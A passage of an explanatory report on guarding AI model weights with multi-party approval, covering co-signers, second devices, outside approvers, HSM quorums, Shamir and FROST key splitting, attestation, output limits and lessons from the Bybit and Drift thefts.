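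The co-signer is optional, and without it OpenPubkey fails the independence test. Heilman's *Open-sourcing OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH)* describes a tool that lets engineers log in to servers with keys that expire after 24 hours by default, and presents it as an advantage that the tool adds no trusted party besides the identity provider. This is reasonable for everyday server access, where the alternative is often forgotten keys that never expire, but for approvers it leaves the provider as a single point of failure. A sample program in the project's library, *example.go*, demonstrates a login with a co-signer, but a company would still have to set up and run its own.

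Security also depends on which program requests the token. *OIDC²* (2023), which proposes a competing design, warns that a malicious service could request a token for its own public key while the user is signing in, and then impersonate the user. OpenPubkey's designers recommend accepting tokens only from trusted programs. *OIDC²* considers it unreasonable to expect users to recognize trusted programs, but an approval system has an easier task because its enforcement point can accept tokens from only one program.

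OpenPubkey also works without a transparency log, a public record that people can search for wrongly issued credentials. A contributor to the blog of Sigstore, a similar project for signing software, attributes both OpenPubkey's simplicity and some of its disadvantages to this omission. A company that uses a co-signer should have it keep its own record of every statement it signs. If the identity provider's log has no login matching one of these statements, someone may have forged a token.

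The co-signer needs its own administrators and its own registration of approvers' devices. Registering a device for anyone with a valid token from the identity provider would repeat the mistake of trusting the first key. A co-signer gives no protection when an attacker controls the approver's computer, because the private key is on that computer. Compared with keys registered at the enforcement point, it adds a service to keep running, and an outage stops every approval. Its main advantage is that it can serve many systems at once, so a company with a single weight store has less reason to build one.

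Google Cloud offers a milder second check for companies that use an external identity provider. After the external login, Google can present a further challenge if it judges the login suspicious based on its own analysis. An attacker who controls the external provider might avoid the challenge by making the login look normal, so approvers should face a second check every time.

### Approval on a second device platform

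The arrangements described so far mainly address compromised login systems, but an attacker may control the approvers' computers instead. Barrett and colleagues call this a key weakness of multi-party authorization in large organizations, where the approvers often all use the same kind of centrally managed workstation.

The traditional solution is to give each person two workstations, one for email and browsing and a more trusted one for sensitive work. Google found this expensive and difficult to sustain. Users eventually wanted much the same features on both machines, and once managers turned their attention elsewhere, people had less incentive to maintain the second set.

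Google therefore uses a control that it calls three-factor authorization, or 3FA, in which the requester confirms a risky operation on a hardened phone:

1. The requester starts the operation from a fully managed desktop workstation. Google can refuse such requests from any other kind of device.
2. The production system that receives the request asks for a signed approval from a separate 3FA service.
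3. The 3FA service displays the request on the requester's phone. Google uses the system that already sends login notifications to Android phones. A company without such a system can build a simple web page that the requester opens on the phone.
4. The requester reads the request and confirms it.
5. The 3FA service signs a statement that it sent the request to the phone, that the phone showed it to the requester and that the requester acknowledged it. The production system then goes ahead.

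Barrett and colleagues consider phones somewhat easier to harden than workstations. Users are more willing to accept restrictions on a phone, such as extra network monitoring, a short list of permitted apps and connections to only a few web addresses.

With 3FA, the requester confirms their own request on a second device, so a dishonest employee can confirm a theft as easily as legitimate work. Barrett and colleagues state that 3FA protects against a broad compromise of workstations but, on its own, gives no protection against insiders. Because multi-party authorization does stop a lone insider, they recommend combining the two, with 3FA for the requester and a simple web-based approval from a second person. They judge the combination strong against most of these threats, even when several occur together, and not very burdensome for the organization.

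For model weights, this combination leaves a gap. Suppose a dishonest researcher can also install software on the company's workstations, or works with someone who can. The researcher confirms the request on their own phone, and the malicious software clicks "approve" on a colleague's workstation. A company should therefore require approvers to confirm on hardened devices too, at least for full copies and transfers.

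The security of phone approval also depends on how the phones are managed and how approvers sign in on them. Microsoft's Intune, which the attackers in the Stryker case probably used to erase devices, can manage computers and phones from one console. If a company uses it that way, an attacker who controls the console may control both. Barrett and colleagues do not specify how the person holding the phone proves their identity. If approvers sign in to the 3FA page through the ordinary identity provider, an attacker who controls that provider can open the page on another phone. Requiring a key that is protected by the phone's hardware and registered at the enforcement point would prevent this.

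### Confirmation in person or by a prearranged call

Approvers can also check a request by contacting the requester without using the approval system. AWS advises approvers of backup recoveries to confirm through a separate channel that the request is legitimate and urgent, even though only certain accounts can make such requests. A useful procedure for a call would be:

1. When they join, approvers and likely requesters exchange phone numbers in person and agree on secret words. They write these down on paper or keep them on a device outside the company's network.
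2. An approver who receives a request calls the requester at that number. The approver never relies on an incoming call.
3. The requester states the model, the destination and the reason before the approver reads out anything from the screen.
4. The requester gives the next secret word, which neither of them uses again.

Callers need the secret words because a familiar voice or face no longer proves much. Software can imitate a person's voice from a short recording and replace a face during a live video call. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with faked colleagues. The employee had doubted the original message but was reassured by the call. Personal questions are a poor substitute for words agreed in advance, because an attacker who has read the company's email can answer many of them.

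An attacker cannot use forgery to answer a call to a number they do not control. But the approver is relying on the identity provider again if they look up the number in the staff directory, or if they call through company meeting software that employees sign in to with their usual accounts. An attacker can also persuade a phone company to move the number to another SIM card. The secret words protect against this unless the requester has stored them where the attacker can find them.

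Another limitation of a call is that its result does not reach the enforcement point. The call helps a real approver decide, but an attacker who can forge that approver's consent will skip it. For rare operations, a company can close this gap by having two custodians at the site check the approvals before they act, perhaps by each calling a different approver. The custodians then become part of the verification path, and the equipment must not release the weights without them.

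Meeting in person is stronger still, because forged audio and video don't work when people who know each other are in the same room. It is practical for opening a data center, shipping disks or registering keys. It would take too much time for daily research sessions, and even calls become difficult when approvers work in several time zones.

### An approver from an outside body

An approver may also come from another organization, such as an audit firm, an insurer or a government agency. That organization verifies the approver's identity with its own login system and provides the approver's devices. The enforcement point stores the approver's public key and counts their signature like any other. An attacker who controls every system in the company can't produce this approval.

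The outside approver also protects against the company's own leaders. Executives can pressure employees and replace administrators, but they have less power over someone who works elsewhere. Wu and colleagues treat an outside service that can accept or refuse a request as a contributor to the decision, and they caution against dismissing it as part of the surroundings. A refusal is effective only if the company needs the outside approver's agreement to change the enforcement point's rules.

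Existing products could support this arrangement. AWS lets a company use an approval team from a different AWS organization, and another body could in principle own that organization. The second tenant in Microsoft's design could also belong to a different body.

The Ronin theft shows how an outside approver can stop being an independent check. Axie DAO was formally separate from Sky Mavis, but it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign for it, and the attacker used that permission. An outside approver should never give the company its key or standing permission to sign on its behalf, even in busy periods.

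Outside approvers may also agree too readily. Barrett and colleagues make this point about external private auditors, who may want to be hired again. An outsider also knows less about the company's work and may not recognize an unusual request. Companies will worry about confidentiality, because requests can reveal unreleased models and planned data centers. If the rule requires the outsider's approval every time, one person on vacation can stop all such operations, so the outside body should provide at least two people.

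### Requiring both systems or accepting either

Some security experts would object to adding login systems, because each one needs updates, monitoring and administrators, and may still have open accounts for people who have left. AWS advises companies to manage identities in one place. This is good advice for most purposes, and a neglected second system would be a poor place to keep important permissions.

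The objection is strongest when a company accepts verification from either system. If an approver may use a token from the identity provider or a registered key, an attacker can choose whichever is easier to obtain, and every additional system gives the attacker another chance. This is why, in the earlier calculation, splitting five approvers between two providers and accepting any two approvals was worse than keeping all five on one provider.

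If the company requires both systems, the attacker has to compromise both. A former employee's forgotten account in the second system cannot approve anything without a valid token from the first. NIST similarly notes that a thief who intercepts a key mailed by an administrator still needs a token from the identity provider. A neglected second system may provide little protection, but it does not make a false approval easier. However, an outage in either system stops legitimate approvals.

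A company that uses two systems to verify approvers can end up with the protection of only one without noticing. The approval service might accept a token alone when the key check is unavailable, so an attacker could bypass that check by causing an outage. The service desk might register a new key for anyone who can log in through the identity provider. An administrator might switch off the second check during an emergency and forget to switch it back on.

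A second system can also give attackers another way into the network. They might break into a badly maintained co-signer and use it to reach other machines. Companies can limit this risk by giving the second system only a few approvers, no other applications and no access to the rest of the network. They can also use it only for copying or transferring weights and changing the safeguards, and keep the single identity provider for everything else.

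The table compares the arrangements, assuming that the company requires the additional check and does not merely offer it as an alternative.

| Arrangement | Protects against an attacker who controls | Fails if the attacker controls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second identity provider for some approvers | Either provider | Both providers, or a supplier behind both | Separate administrators |
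| Keys registered at the enforcement point | The identity provider and its service desk | The list of keys, or enough approvers' devices | Registration in person and some software |
| Co-signer for each approver | The identity provider or the co-signer | Both of them, or enough approvers' devices | A service that must always be available |
| Second, hardened device platform | The ordinary workstations | Both platforms, or a console that manages both | Extra devices and separate management |
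| Prearranged call | The requester's account | The approver's account, unless custodians also call | Staff time for every request |
| Meeting in person | Login systems, phones and video | The people themselves, or equipment that accepts remote commands | Travel and delay |
| Outside approver, always required | All the company's login systems and devices | The enforcement point's rules, or the outside body as well | Delay, contracts and confidentiality |

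### A design for a laboratory with five approvers

In the earlier example with three Windows laptops and two Macs, five of the shared dependencies are single points of failure, because compromising any one of them could produce a 3-of-5 quorum. A laboratory can remove most of them by combining several of the arrangements.

Approvers A, B, C and D work for the laboratory, and E works for an audit firm. The laboratory keeps the 3-of-5 rule for full copies, transfers to other sites and changes to the safeguards. Each approval needs a token from the approver's identity provider and a signature made with a key registered at the enforcement point.

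A and B approve on iPhones, C and D on Android phones, and E on a small laptop that the audit firm manages, together with a security key. None of them uses their ordinary laptop. Each pair of phones has its own management software and administrators, and none of these administrators signs in through the laboratory's identity provider. The third type of device is necessary because if all five people used the two phone platforms, at least three would share one, and a flaw in that platform could let an attacker obtain a quorum of approvals.

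The signing keys of A to D remain in the secure hardware of their phones. The laboratory turns off any feature that copies keys to a cloud account, since whoever took over the account could obtain the key as well. The system then works as follows:

1. All five approvers meet in one room. Two members of the security team, neither of whom administers the identity provider, check their identities and record their public keys. Each approver compares the recorded key with the one on their own device.
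2. The security team loads the five keys into the enforcement point, together with the identity provider that may vouch for each person. For E, this is the audit firm's provider.
3. An engineer files a request through the approval service. The enforcement point creates a challenge that covers the model, the destination and the expiry time.
4. Approvers open the request on their approval devices and sign in. For a transfer to another site, each of them also calls the engineer and asks for the next secret word.
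5. An approver who agrees unlocks the signing key, which signs the challenge. The approval service forwards the token and the signature to the enforcement point.
6. The enforcement point checks both and confirms that the token came from the right provider for that person. It releases the decryption key after three different approvers have passed.

The next table applies the earlier method to this design.

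| What the attacker controls | Approvals it can supply | Enough for 3-of-5? |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's identity provider, its administrators or its service desk | None, without the registered keys | No |
| The software that manages ordinary laptops | None | No |
| The approval service | None by itself, but it could mislead approvers about what they are signing | Possibly |
| The management software for one pair of phones | Two | No |
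| A flaw in one phone platform | Two | No |
| The audit firm's systems | One | No |
| The enforcement point or its list of keys | It needs none | Yes |

An attacker who controls the management software for one pair of phones still needs another approver. Taking over both pairs would be enough but would require two separate compromises. Three of the laboratory's employees could also agree to release the weights without E, because the rule does not require E's approval. A laboratory that wants protection against its own executives would have to change the rule and ask the audit firm for a second person.

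The four phones, one laptop and security key are inexpensive, but separate administrators are harder to find. A laboratory that cannot implement the whole design at first should begin by registering keys in person. In-person registration prevents the identity provider and the service desk from supplying approvals, even if everyone still uses an ordinary laptop. The laboratory can add separate devices later. The approval service could still show approvers a false request, and whoever controls the enforcement point could still release the weights without any approvals.

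## Enforcing the quorum with divided keys and secure hardware

How easily someone can bypass the enforcement point depends on what an approval changes. In the simplest systems, it changes one database entry. The approval service marks a request "approved", and the program that hands out the weights checks that entry before releasing them.

Such an entry restricts only the programs that check it. A database administrator can edit it. A storage administrator can copy the weight files from the disk, or restore a backup on another machine, without using the approval service.

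A company can instead make the weights impossible to decrypt until a quorum has taken part. The storage administrator's copy is then unreadable, and editing the database does not unlock it as long as the device that holds the key checks the approvals itself. Thiergart and colleagues allow either approach, but this one is stronger. An assessor who finds only approval software should ask what stops the administrators of the underlying systems from bypassing it.

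### Wrapping the key that encrypts the weights

Companies usually require a quorum for access to large files by using envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts the first. They normally keep the second key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them only under fixed rules.

1. The company generates a random data key and encrypts one model's weights with it.
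2. The HSM encrypts, or wraps, the data key under a master key that never leaves the HSM.
3. The company stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights and deletes the unwrapped one.
4. When a server needs the model, someone sends the wrapped data key to the HSM with a request. The HSM unwraps it only if a quorum agrees.
5. The server receives the data key over an encrypted connection and decrypts the weights.

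An HSM would take too long to decrypt terabytes of weights, but it can unwrap a 32-byte key almost instantly. The company can also replace the master key without re-encrypting the weights, and give each model its own data key so that approval to load a small model does not permit decryption of the largest one.

The chain protects the weights only if every route to them goes through the master key. An engineer might wrap the same data key under another master key for a backup, and if that key has no quorum, an attacker could use it to avoid the quorum. Training software may save unencrypted copies of the weights as it runs. A server that keeps the data key after an approved release can later decrypt any copy of those files without further approval. Replacing the master key does not prevent this. The company has to encrypt the weights again under a new data key, and the old key will still decrypt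 any encrypted copy made earlier.

At SL3, RAND says that devices storing such keys should not run less secure applications or serve any other organization. A developer that rents an HSM from a cloud provider should therefore ask whether other customers share the hardware.

### Dividing a key with Shamir's method

One way to require a quorum is to divide the master key among the approvers. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each approver receives a different point on the line.

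The following 2-of-3 example uses arithmetic modulo 17, in which only the remainder after division by 17 counts. In this arithmetic 19 becomes 2, and −5 becomes 12. Suppose the secret is 12 and the company picks a random slope of 7:

**f(x) = 12 + 7x (mod 17)**

- Approver A receives f(1) = 19, which becomes 2.
- Approver B receives f(2) = 26, which becomes 9.
- Approver C receives f(3) = 33, which becomes 16.

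The company then deletes the secret and the slope. If A and B combine their shares, they find the slope from the difference, 9 − 2 = 7. Going back one step from A's point gives 2 − 7 = −5, which becomes 12. B and C also get a slope of 7, and going back two steps from B's point gives 9 − 14 = −5, which again becomes 12. A and C are two steps apart, so they divide their difference of 14 by two to get the slope of 7, then go back from A's point to reach 12.

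Without another share, A knows only that the line has a height of 2 at x = 1. For every possible secret, exactly one slope fits that point. The table shows four of the 17 possibilities.

| If the secret were | The slope would be | B's share would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 14 | 16 |
| 12 | 7 | 9 |
| 16 | 3 | 5 |

Since the company chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets are as likely as they were before A received a share, and no amount of computing power changes that. Cutting a 256-bit key in half would be much less secure, because the holder of one half would have only 128 bits left to guess. Larger quorums use curves instead of lines. A parabola, for example, gives a 3-of-n rule because three points determine it.

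The method's main weakness is that the whole key exists on one machine when the approvers rebuild it. An attacker who controls that machine can copy the key and never need the approvers again. The machine that first created the shares presents the same risk. The shares are also not tied to any request, so A and B might rebuild the key to load a model in one data center while the machine's operator uses it to decrypt a copy somewhere else.

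A dishonest participant can also cheat while the group rebuilds the key. Suppose B submits 10 instead of 9. The group then calculates a slope of 8 and a secret of 2 − 8 = −6, or 11, and finds that the key does not work. B alone knows that adding one to the share lowered the result by one, so B can correct 11 to 12 and recover the real key. Systems can prevent this by publishing a mathematical commitment to each share when they create it, so that the other participants can check the share before using it.

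These problems are easiest to manage when the key is rarely needed and the approvers can gather at an offline computer. Shamir's method therefore works well for backing up a master key but is poorly suited to approving everyday requests.

### Signing together without rebuilding the key

In a threshold signature scheme, k approvers jointly produce one signature without assembling the signing key in one place. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published one such scheme, FROST, in 2020. RFC 9591 (2024), part of the series that specifies internet protocols, describes how to implement it.

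FROST divides a signing key by Shamir's method. It then uses the fact that a Schnorr signature, a common type of digital signature, involves the key only in a multiplication and an addition:

**z = r + c × s**

Here s is the signing key, r is a fresh random number, and c is a number calculated from the message and some public values. In the earlier example, the secret always equals twice A's share minus B's share. Each approver's device can therefore calculate its own part of the signature. If c is 3, A's device picks the random number 6 and B's device picks 8, then:

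- A's part is 6 + 3 × 2 × 2 = 18, which becomes 1.
- B's part is 8 − 3 × 9 = −19, which becomes 15.
- The two parts add up to 16.

Someone with the whole key and a random number of 14 would calculate 14 + 3 × 12 = 50, which also becomes 16. The signature is the same, but neither device has held the whole key or the other's share. The random numbers hide the shares, so a device must never reuse one.

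The devices sign in two rounds. They first commit to their random numbers, then send their parts of the signature to a coordinator, which adds them up. FROST uses two random numbers per device to prevent an attack that combines several signing sessions. An attacker who controls the coordinator can block a signature but cannot forge one with fewer than k shares. If a device sends a faulty part, the attempt fails, but the coordinator can identify the device and try again with another.

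RFC 9591 describes key creation by a trusted dealer that briefly holds the whole key. Other protocols avoid this by having the devices create their shares together.

A FROST signature cannot decrypt the data key, so an HSM or another key store still has to check the signature and unwrap the key. Whoever controls that store can unwrap the key without a signature. With threshold decryption, a related technique, the approvers' devices would unwrap the data key jointly. The master key would then never exist in one place, though the server would still receive the whole data key. RFC 9591 covers only signatures, so threshold decryption needs a different protocol.

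### Quorum rules inside an HSM

An HSM can also keep the master key whole and enforce the quorum itself, by checking signatures against the keys that approvers have registered. *Approvers*, from the Swiss HSM maker Securosys, describes such a device.

Amazon's CloudHSM service, which rents out HSMs, has a similar procedure. AWS's *Register a user's token-sign quorum strategy using CloudHSM CLI* covers the preparation, in which an administrator registers a public key along with a signed token. To protect weights, a company should verify who is registering each key in the ways described in the previous section. AWS then explains the approvals, using changes to the HSM's own user accounts as the example:

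1. An officer, as AWS's older software calls an HSM administrator, logs in and requests a quorum token for one type of operation. This token is a small file created by the HSM and has nothing to do with the login tokens of an identity provider.
2. The officer sends the file to the other officers. Those who agree sign it with their private keys, outside the HSM.
3. The officer lists the approvers and their signatures in an approval file and submits it to the HSM.
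4. The HSM marks the token as approved if it has enough valid signatures.
5. The officer carries out one operation, which uses up the token. The token also becomes invalid if the officer logs out or loses the connection.

In the example, the officer who requests the token also signs it, and this signature counts as one of the two required approvals, so only one other person has to agree. The token identifies the officer and the type of operation but not the account to be changed, so colleagues who think they are approving a new account could be approving the deletion of an old one.

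The token also displays a countdown, but AWS notes that officers can still use it after the countdown reaches zero. If a change to a user account fails on one HSM in a group, AWS does not automatically copy the change to that HSM. A company that removes an approver should therefore check the user list on every HSM.

CloudHSM can also require a quorum for some uses of a master key. AWS lists wrapping, unwrapping, sharing and unsharing a key, changing its attributes, and signing with it, but not ordinary decryption. If the master key is allowed to decrypt, someone might recover the data key that way without any approvals. The company should switch off that permission and use only the unwrapping operation. Switching the permission back on would change an attribute, which can require a quorum. AWS's *Generate a symmetric AES key with CloudHSM CLI* includes a sample key that has a quorum but is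 also allowed to decrypt, so engineers should not copy that sample for a master key.

The HSM's own rules need protection too. AWS requires the quorum for changing quorum values to be at least as large as the quorum for managing users, so an attacker can't lower the user-management quorum with fewer approvals than it requires. But AWS does not list registering an approver's public key among the operations that can require a quorum, so a company should test whether someone who has only an approver's HSM password can replace that approver's key.

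Other HSMs allow more detailed rules. A rule in Securosys' *authorization policy* can combine several groups of approvers, each with its own quorum, and add a waiting period and a time limit. A laboratory could require two of its four employees, one of two outside auditors and a 24-hour wait before the HSM unwraps a data key. The hardware would then enforce the rule of one approval from each pool. Administrators have to set the time limit carefully, because an approval with a limit of zero never expires. According to Securosys, when a company registers an approver with a certificate, the HSM normally extracts only the public key. Revoking the certificate elsewhere may therefore not remove the approver.

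Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* describes how people who meet in person can unlock an HSM's administrative functions with physical keys and a handheld device that communicates directly with the HSM. Malicious software on a nearby workstation cannot record the secret because nobody types it there. The ceremonies that protect the internet's root key also bring people and HSMs together in one room.

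Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* describes separate roles for proposing, approving and executing a change. Customers create a key pair for each quorum member, and the guide recommends keeping these keys on physical devices.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Shamir's method | Threshold signatures | HSM quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cheat | Any k holders, without leaving a record; whoever controls the machine that creates or rebuilds the key | Any k holders; whoever controls the key store that checks the signature | Any k approvers; whoever controls the HSM's software or its list of approvers |
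| Speed | Instant calculation, but the shares have to reach one machine | Two rounds of messages between devices | One signature from each approver, at any time |
| One approver's key is lost | The others can rebuild the key and issue new shares | The others can issue new shares | The company registers a new public key |
| Too few approvers are left | The key is lost, along with anything only it can decrypt | The company needs a new signing key, but the weights are safe | The master key is locked in the HSM unless there is a backup |

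With Shamir's method, k holders can meet anywhere and rebuild the key, and the company may never find out. With the other two methods, dishonest approvers still need the key store or HSM to act on their signatures, so it can record the request. An HSM can also record which approvers signed, but a FROST signature doesn't show who took part. Removing someone is also harder with divided keys, because enough old shares together still work until the company replaces the key itself.

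For most developers, an HSM quorum is the best choice for regular use. Threshold signatures are more useful when a key store can check only one signature per request. Shamir's method can protect a backup of the master key, but the backup becomes a second route to the weights. If the HSM requires three approvals but any two people with shares can rebuild the backup, an attacker needs to compromise only two people.

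### Releasing the key only to approved software

Even a genuine quorum does not ensure that the data key goes to the right server. The key store can check this through remote attestation, in which a machine proves what hardware it is and what software it has started:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a private key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it.
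3. The key store sends a fresh random number. A protected area of the chip creates a temporary key pair, and the chip signs a report that contains the fingerprints, the random number and the temporary public key.
4. The key store checks the report, compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software and confirms that the quorum has approved this model for this server.
5. The key store encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, so that only the protected area can read it.

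Attestation also makes automatic scaling practical. If every release needed its own single-use approval, as in CloudHSM, starting 200 servers would take 200 rounds of signatures. With attestation, the quorum can approve once a software fingerprint and a fixed number of servers. The key store then releases the data key to each server that passes the checks, up to that number.

The list of approved fingerprints needs the same protection as the list of approvers, and fingerprints of old software versions must be removed. Attestation shows which program is running, not whether it is safe, so a server running a version with a known flaw still passes if that version's fingerprint is on the list. The manufacturer's keys are another shared dependency, because an attacker who stole them could make fake machines appear trustworthy, much as someone with an identity provider's signing key can forge logins.

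RAND goes further at SL4, calling for the key that encrypts the weights to be generated inside the protected area and never leave it. Read strictly, this rules out a central store that sends the same data key to many servers. A company could come close to meeting this requirement by having each server re-encrypt the weights under its own key and then delete the key it received.

Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chips to provide this protection without relying on the host, the ordinary computer that contains them. Weights should arrive encrypted, and a chip should block the host from its memory before decrypting them. Chips should also encrypt what they send to each other. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that the attestation reports are valid and that the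 chips reject unsigned firmware.

According to the March 2026 draft, commercial AI chips do not yet meet these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the host's main processor both to block the host's access to memory and to verify code, so a flaw in that processor can undermine the AI chip's defenses. Manufacturers also do not promise to stop physical attacks. RAND noted the lack of physical protection in 2024 and found the technology not yet ready for production, although its experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was important.

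A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC removes the need to trust the main processor. But such features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable chips in time as an open question. They advise developers to approach chip makers while a new chip is still being designed. Until better chips arrive, attestation can make remote attacks harder, but developers need guards and locked rooms to keep people from tampering with the hardware.

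### Limiting what leaves after decryption

A server has to hold the decrypted weights in memory to run the model, and from then on the quorum can no longer prevent copying. Someone who takes over the program or reads the server's memory can copy the weights without any key, and withdrawing the approval does not remove the weights from memory. A company can restart its servers every few days and require a new release each time, but an attacker may need only hours to copy the weights.

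The remaining defenses are restricted interfaces, which make the weights hard to request, and output limits, which slow their removal. RAND argues for output limits because weights take up terabytes while most useful results are small. One of its SL3 examples is a server that returns at most 400 KB per hour. That is about 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model.

An attacker who controls the server could switch off a software limit, so RAND's SL4 cap is built into the hardware, for instance with low-bandwidth cables. RAND also wants every outside connection to pass through simple, specialized chips that cannot run arbitrary code and accept only a few kinds of request, such as a question for the model.

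Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data with its ASL-3 protections in 2025 and called them more unusual and experimental than its other controls. It expects the limits eventually to become low enough that an attacker would struggle to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of its network. Unusual traffic would alert the security team, which could block it. To set the limits, Anthropic had to learn how data leaves its systems, which it found improved its ability to detect attacks. It regards the limits as a step toward networks with no outside connections, if these become necessary.

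Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. Much depends on how the company uses the model. RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5 percent per year would let a one-terabyte model send out 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB per second. At roughly four bytes per token (the word fragments that models produce), this is about 400 tokens per second across all users. A large public service might produce 500,000 tokens, or 2 MB, per second. An attacker who could replace all that text with pieces of the weights would have the whole terabyte in about six days.

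As with researchers' quotas, the limit has to cover all servers together. If 200 servers may each send out 5 percent of the model's size per year, that adds up to ten full copies.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their bandwidth limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs a company needs, and they require other controls otherwise. They suggest reducing the outputs first, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or by combining experimental results before they leave the enclave. They also recommend monitoring for data hidden inside normal-looking output. The draft sets no specific limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attackers a company expects. A strict limit is easiest to apply to research and training clusters, which can do most of their work without sending much data out. Public services must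 rely more on restricted interfaces and detecting intruders quickly.

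## Showing approvers exactly what they approve

Genuine approvers with separate keys can still approve a theft if an attacker controls what they see. Approvers usually read requests on a web page, and one approval service often supplies that page to all of them. An attacker who changes the page can collect real signatures for an operation nobody meant to approve, without breaking into an identity provider or stealing a key.

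Attackers used this method to take about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation the agency calls TraderTraitor.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit stored ether in a cold wallet, which keeps its keys offline. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), the transaction used in the hack had valid signatures from three of six signers. Dfns, a company that sells wallet software, says each Bybit employee who signed had their own hardware wallet, a small device that holds a private key, but they all reviewed transactions on the same website, Safe{Wallet}.

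The attack took a little over two weeks:

1. On February 4, a developer at Safe, the company behind the website, downloaded a malicious project onto a Mac. The attackers then took over the developer's AWS sessions, which got them past multi-factor authentication, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).
2. On February 19, the attackers added code to a file that Safe's website sends to its users' browsers. This date comes from the security firm Sygnia's investigation, which Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, summarizes.
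3. The code checked who was using the website and behaved normally for everyone except Bybit.
4. On February 21, Bybit's staff began a routine transfer out of the cold wallet. The website showed each signer that transfer. When the signer agreed, the code sent a different transaction to the hardware wallet for signing, then put the original details back.
5. With three signatures collected, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves. Two minutes after the theft, the malicious code was gone from the website.

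Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out what the three people had signed. A wallet of this kind stores the address of a program that contains its rules. The transaction replaced that address with the address of the attackers' program, without moving any money. The attackers' program did not require Bybit's signatures, so they could then empty the wallet of 401,347 ether. Approvers in an AI company might similarly believe that they are approving one copy of a model when they are approving new software for the enforcement point.

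The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia found no sign that the attackers had broken into Bybit's own systems. A list of Bybit's signers, keys and computers would therefore have left out the weak point, which was the website that could supply all three approvals by itself.

The hardware wallets gave the signers only a poor chance to notice the switch. Rivas and colleagues infer that the website showed the intended transfer while the devices received the altered one. Some hardware wallets cannot display such a transaction in readable form, so their owners have to sign without seeing what it does. Others show its contents, but mostly as long strings of characters. The most important difference was that a field called "operation" had the value 1 instead of 0. Even a careful signer might have accepted this, because Bybit had made a legitimate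 transaction with the same value on January 14.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he saw the correct details on the website and did not check the screen of his hardware wallet. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. A safeguard that depends on busy people noticing one digit will eventually fail. Rivas and colleagues advise designers to assume that people will sign without reading.

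### Radiant, Drift and Binance

Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, lost about $50 million in a similar attack in October 2024. Malware on at least three developers' computers made the Safe website appear to show normal transactions while sending malicious ones to the developers' hardware wallets. Giving every signer a different website would not have prevented the Radiant theft, because the attackers changed what each signer's own computer displayed rather than changing one website, as they did at Bybit.

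On April 1, 2026, an attacker took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) reports that industry experts suspected North Korea. BlockSec (2026) found that the attacker had used phishing or misleading requests to get two of the five members of Drift's Security Council to sign malicious transactions in advance. Drift's own statement, in The Hacker News' *Drift Loses $285 Million* (2026), refers to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals", which leaves some doubt about how the attacker got the approvals. With enough approvals, the attacker took over Drift's administrative rights within minutes and removed all its withdrawal limits.

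On Solana, the network Drift uses, a signed transaction normally expires after about a minute. The research firm Four Pillars explains that the attacker avoided this limit with a durable nonce, a feature that lets people sign a transaction now and execute it later. The attacker prepared four accounts for this purpose about nine days before the theft. Drift moved to a new group of signers four days after that, but the attack still succeeded. A company that guards weights should make approvals expire quickly and cancel unused ones when it changes its approvers.

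Removing people from the process does not solve the problem. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Donnelly (2026) writes in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote, and that nobody stole its keys. Exchanges let such systems pay out automatically so that customers can withdraw money quickly. In CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026), a lawyer suggests that the attacker may have hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money. A key store is open to the same attack if it acts on instructions from its approval service without checking the approvers' signatures.

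Donnelly counted $2.84 billion of the stolen money as frozen one day after the theft. Nobody can freeze stolen weights.

### Fixing the request in a signed record

A display is a shared dependency if it can mislead enough approvers to meet the quorum. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* recommends validating each transaction through several independent channels. A company can do this for weights by turning every access request into a fixed record that each approver reads on a device that generates its own display.

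The record relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A signature on the record's hash therefore applies to that exact record and no other. The record needs at least these fields:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 2041 | Using one approval twice |
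| Model | Model M, with the hash of its encrypted weights | Replacing a small test model with the largest one |
| Operation | Copy | Turning permission to copy into permission to change the safeguards |
| Destination | Server 12, North data center, with the server's public key | Giving the same name to another machine |
| Number of copies | 1 | Making extra copies |
| Requester and purpose | An engineer's name and a project number | Approving a request that has no legitimate reason |
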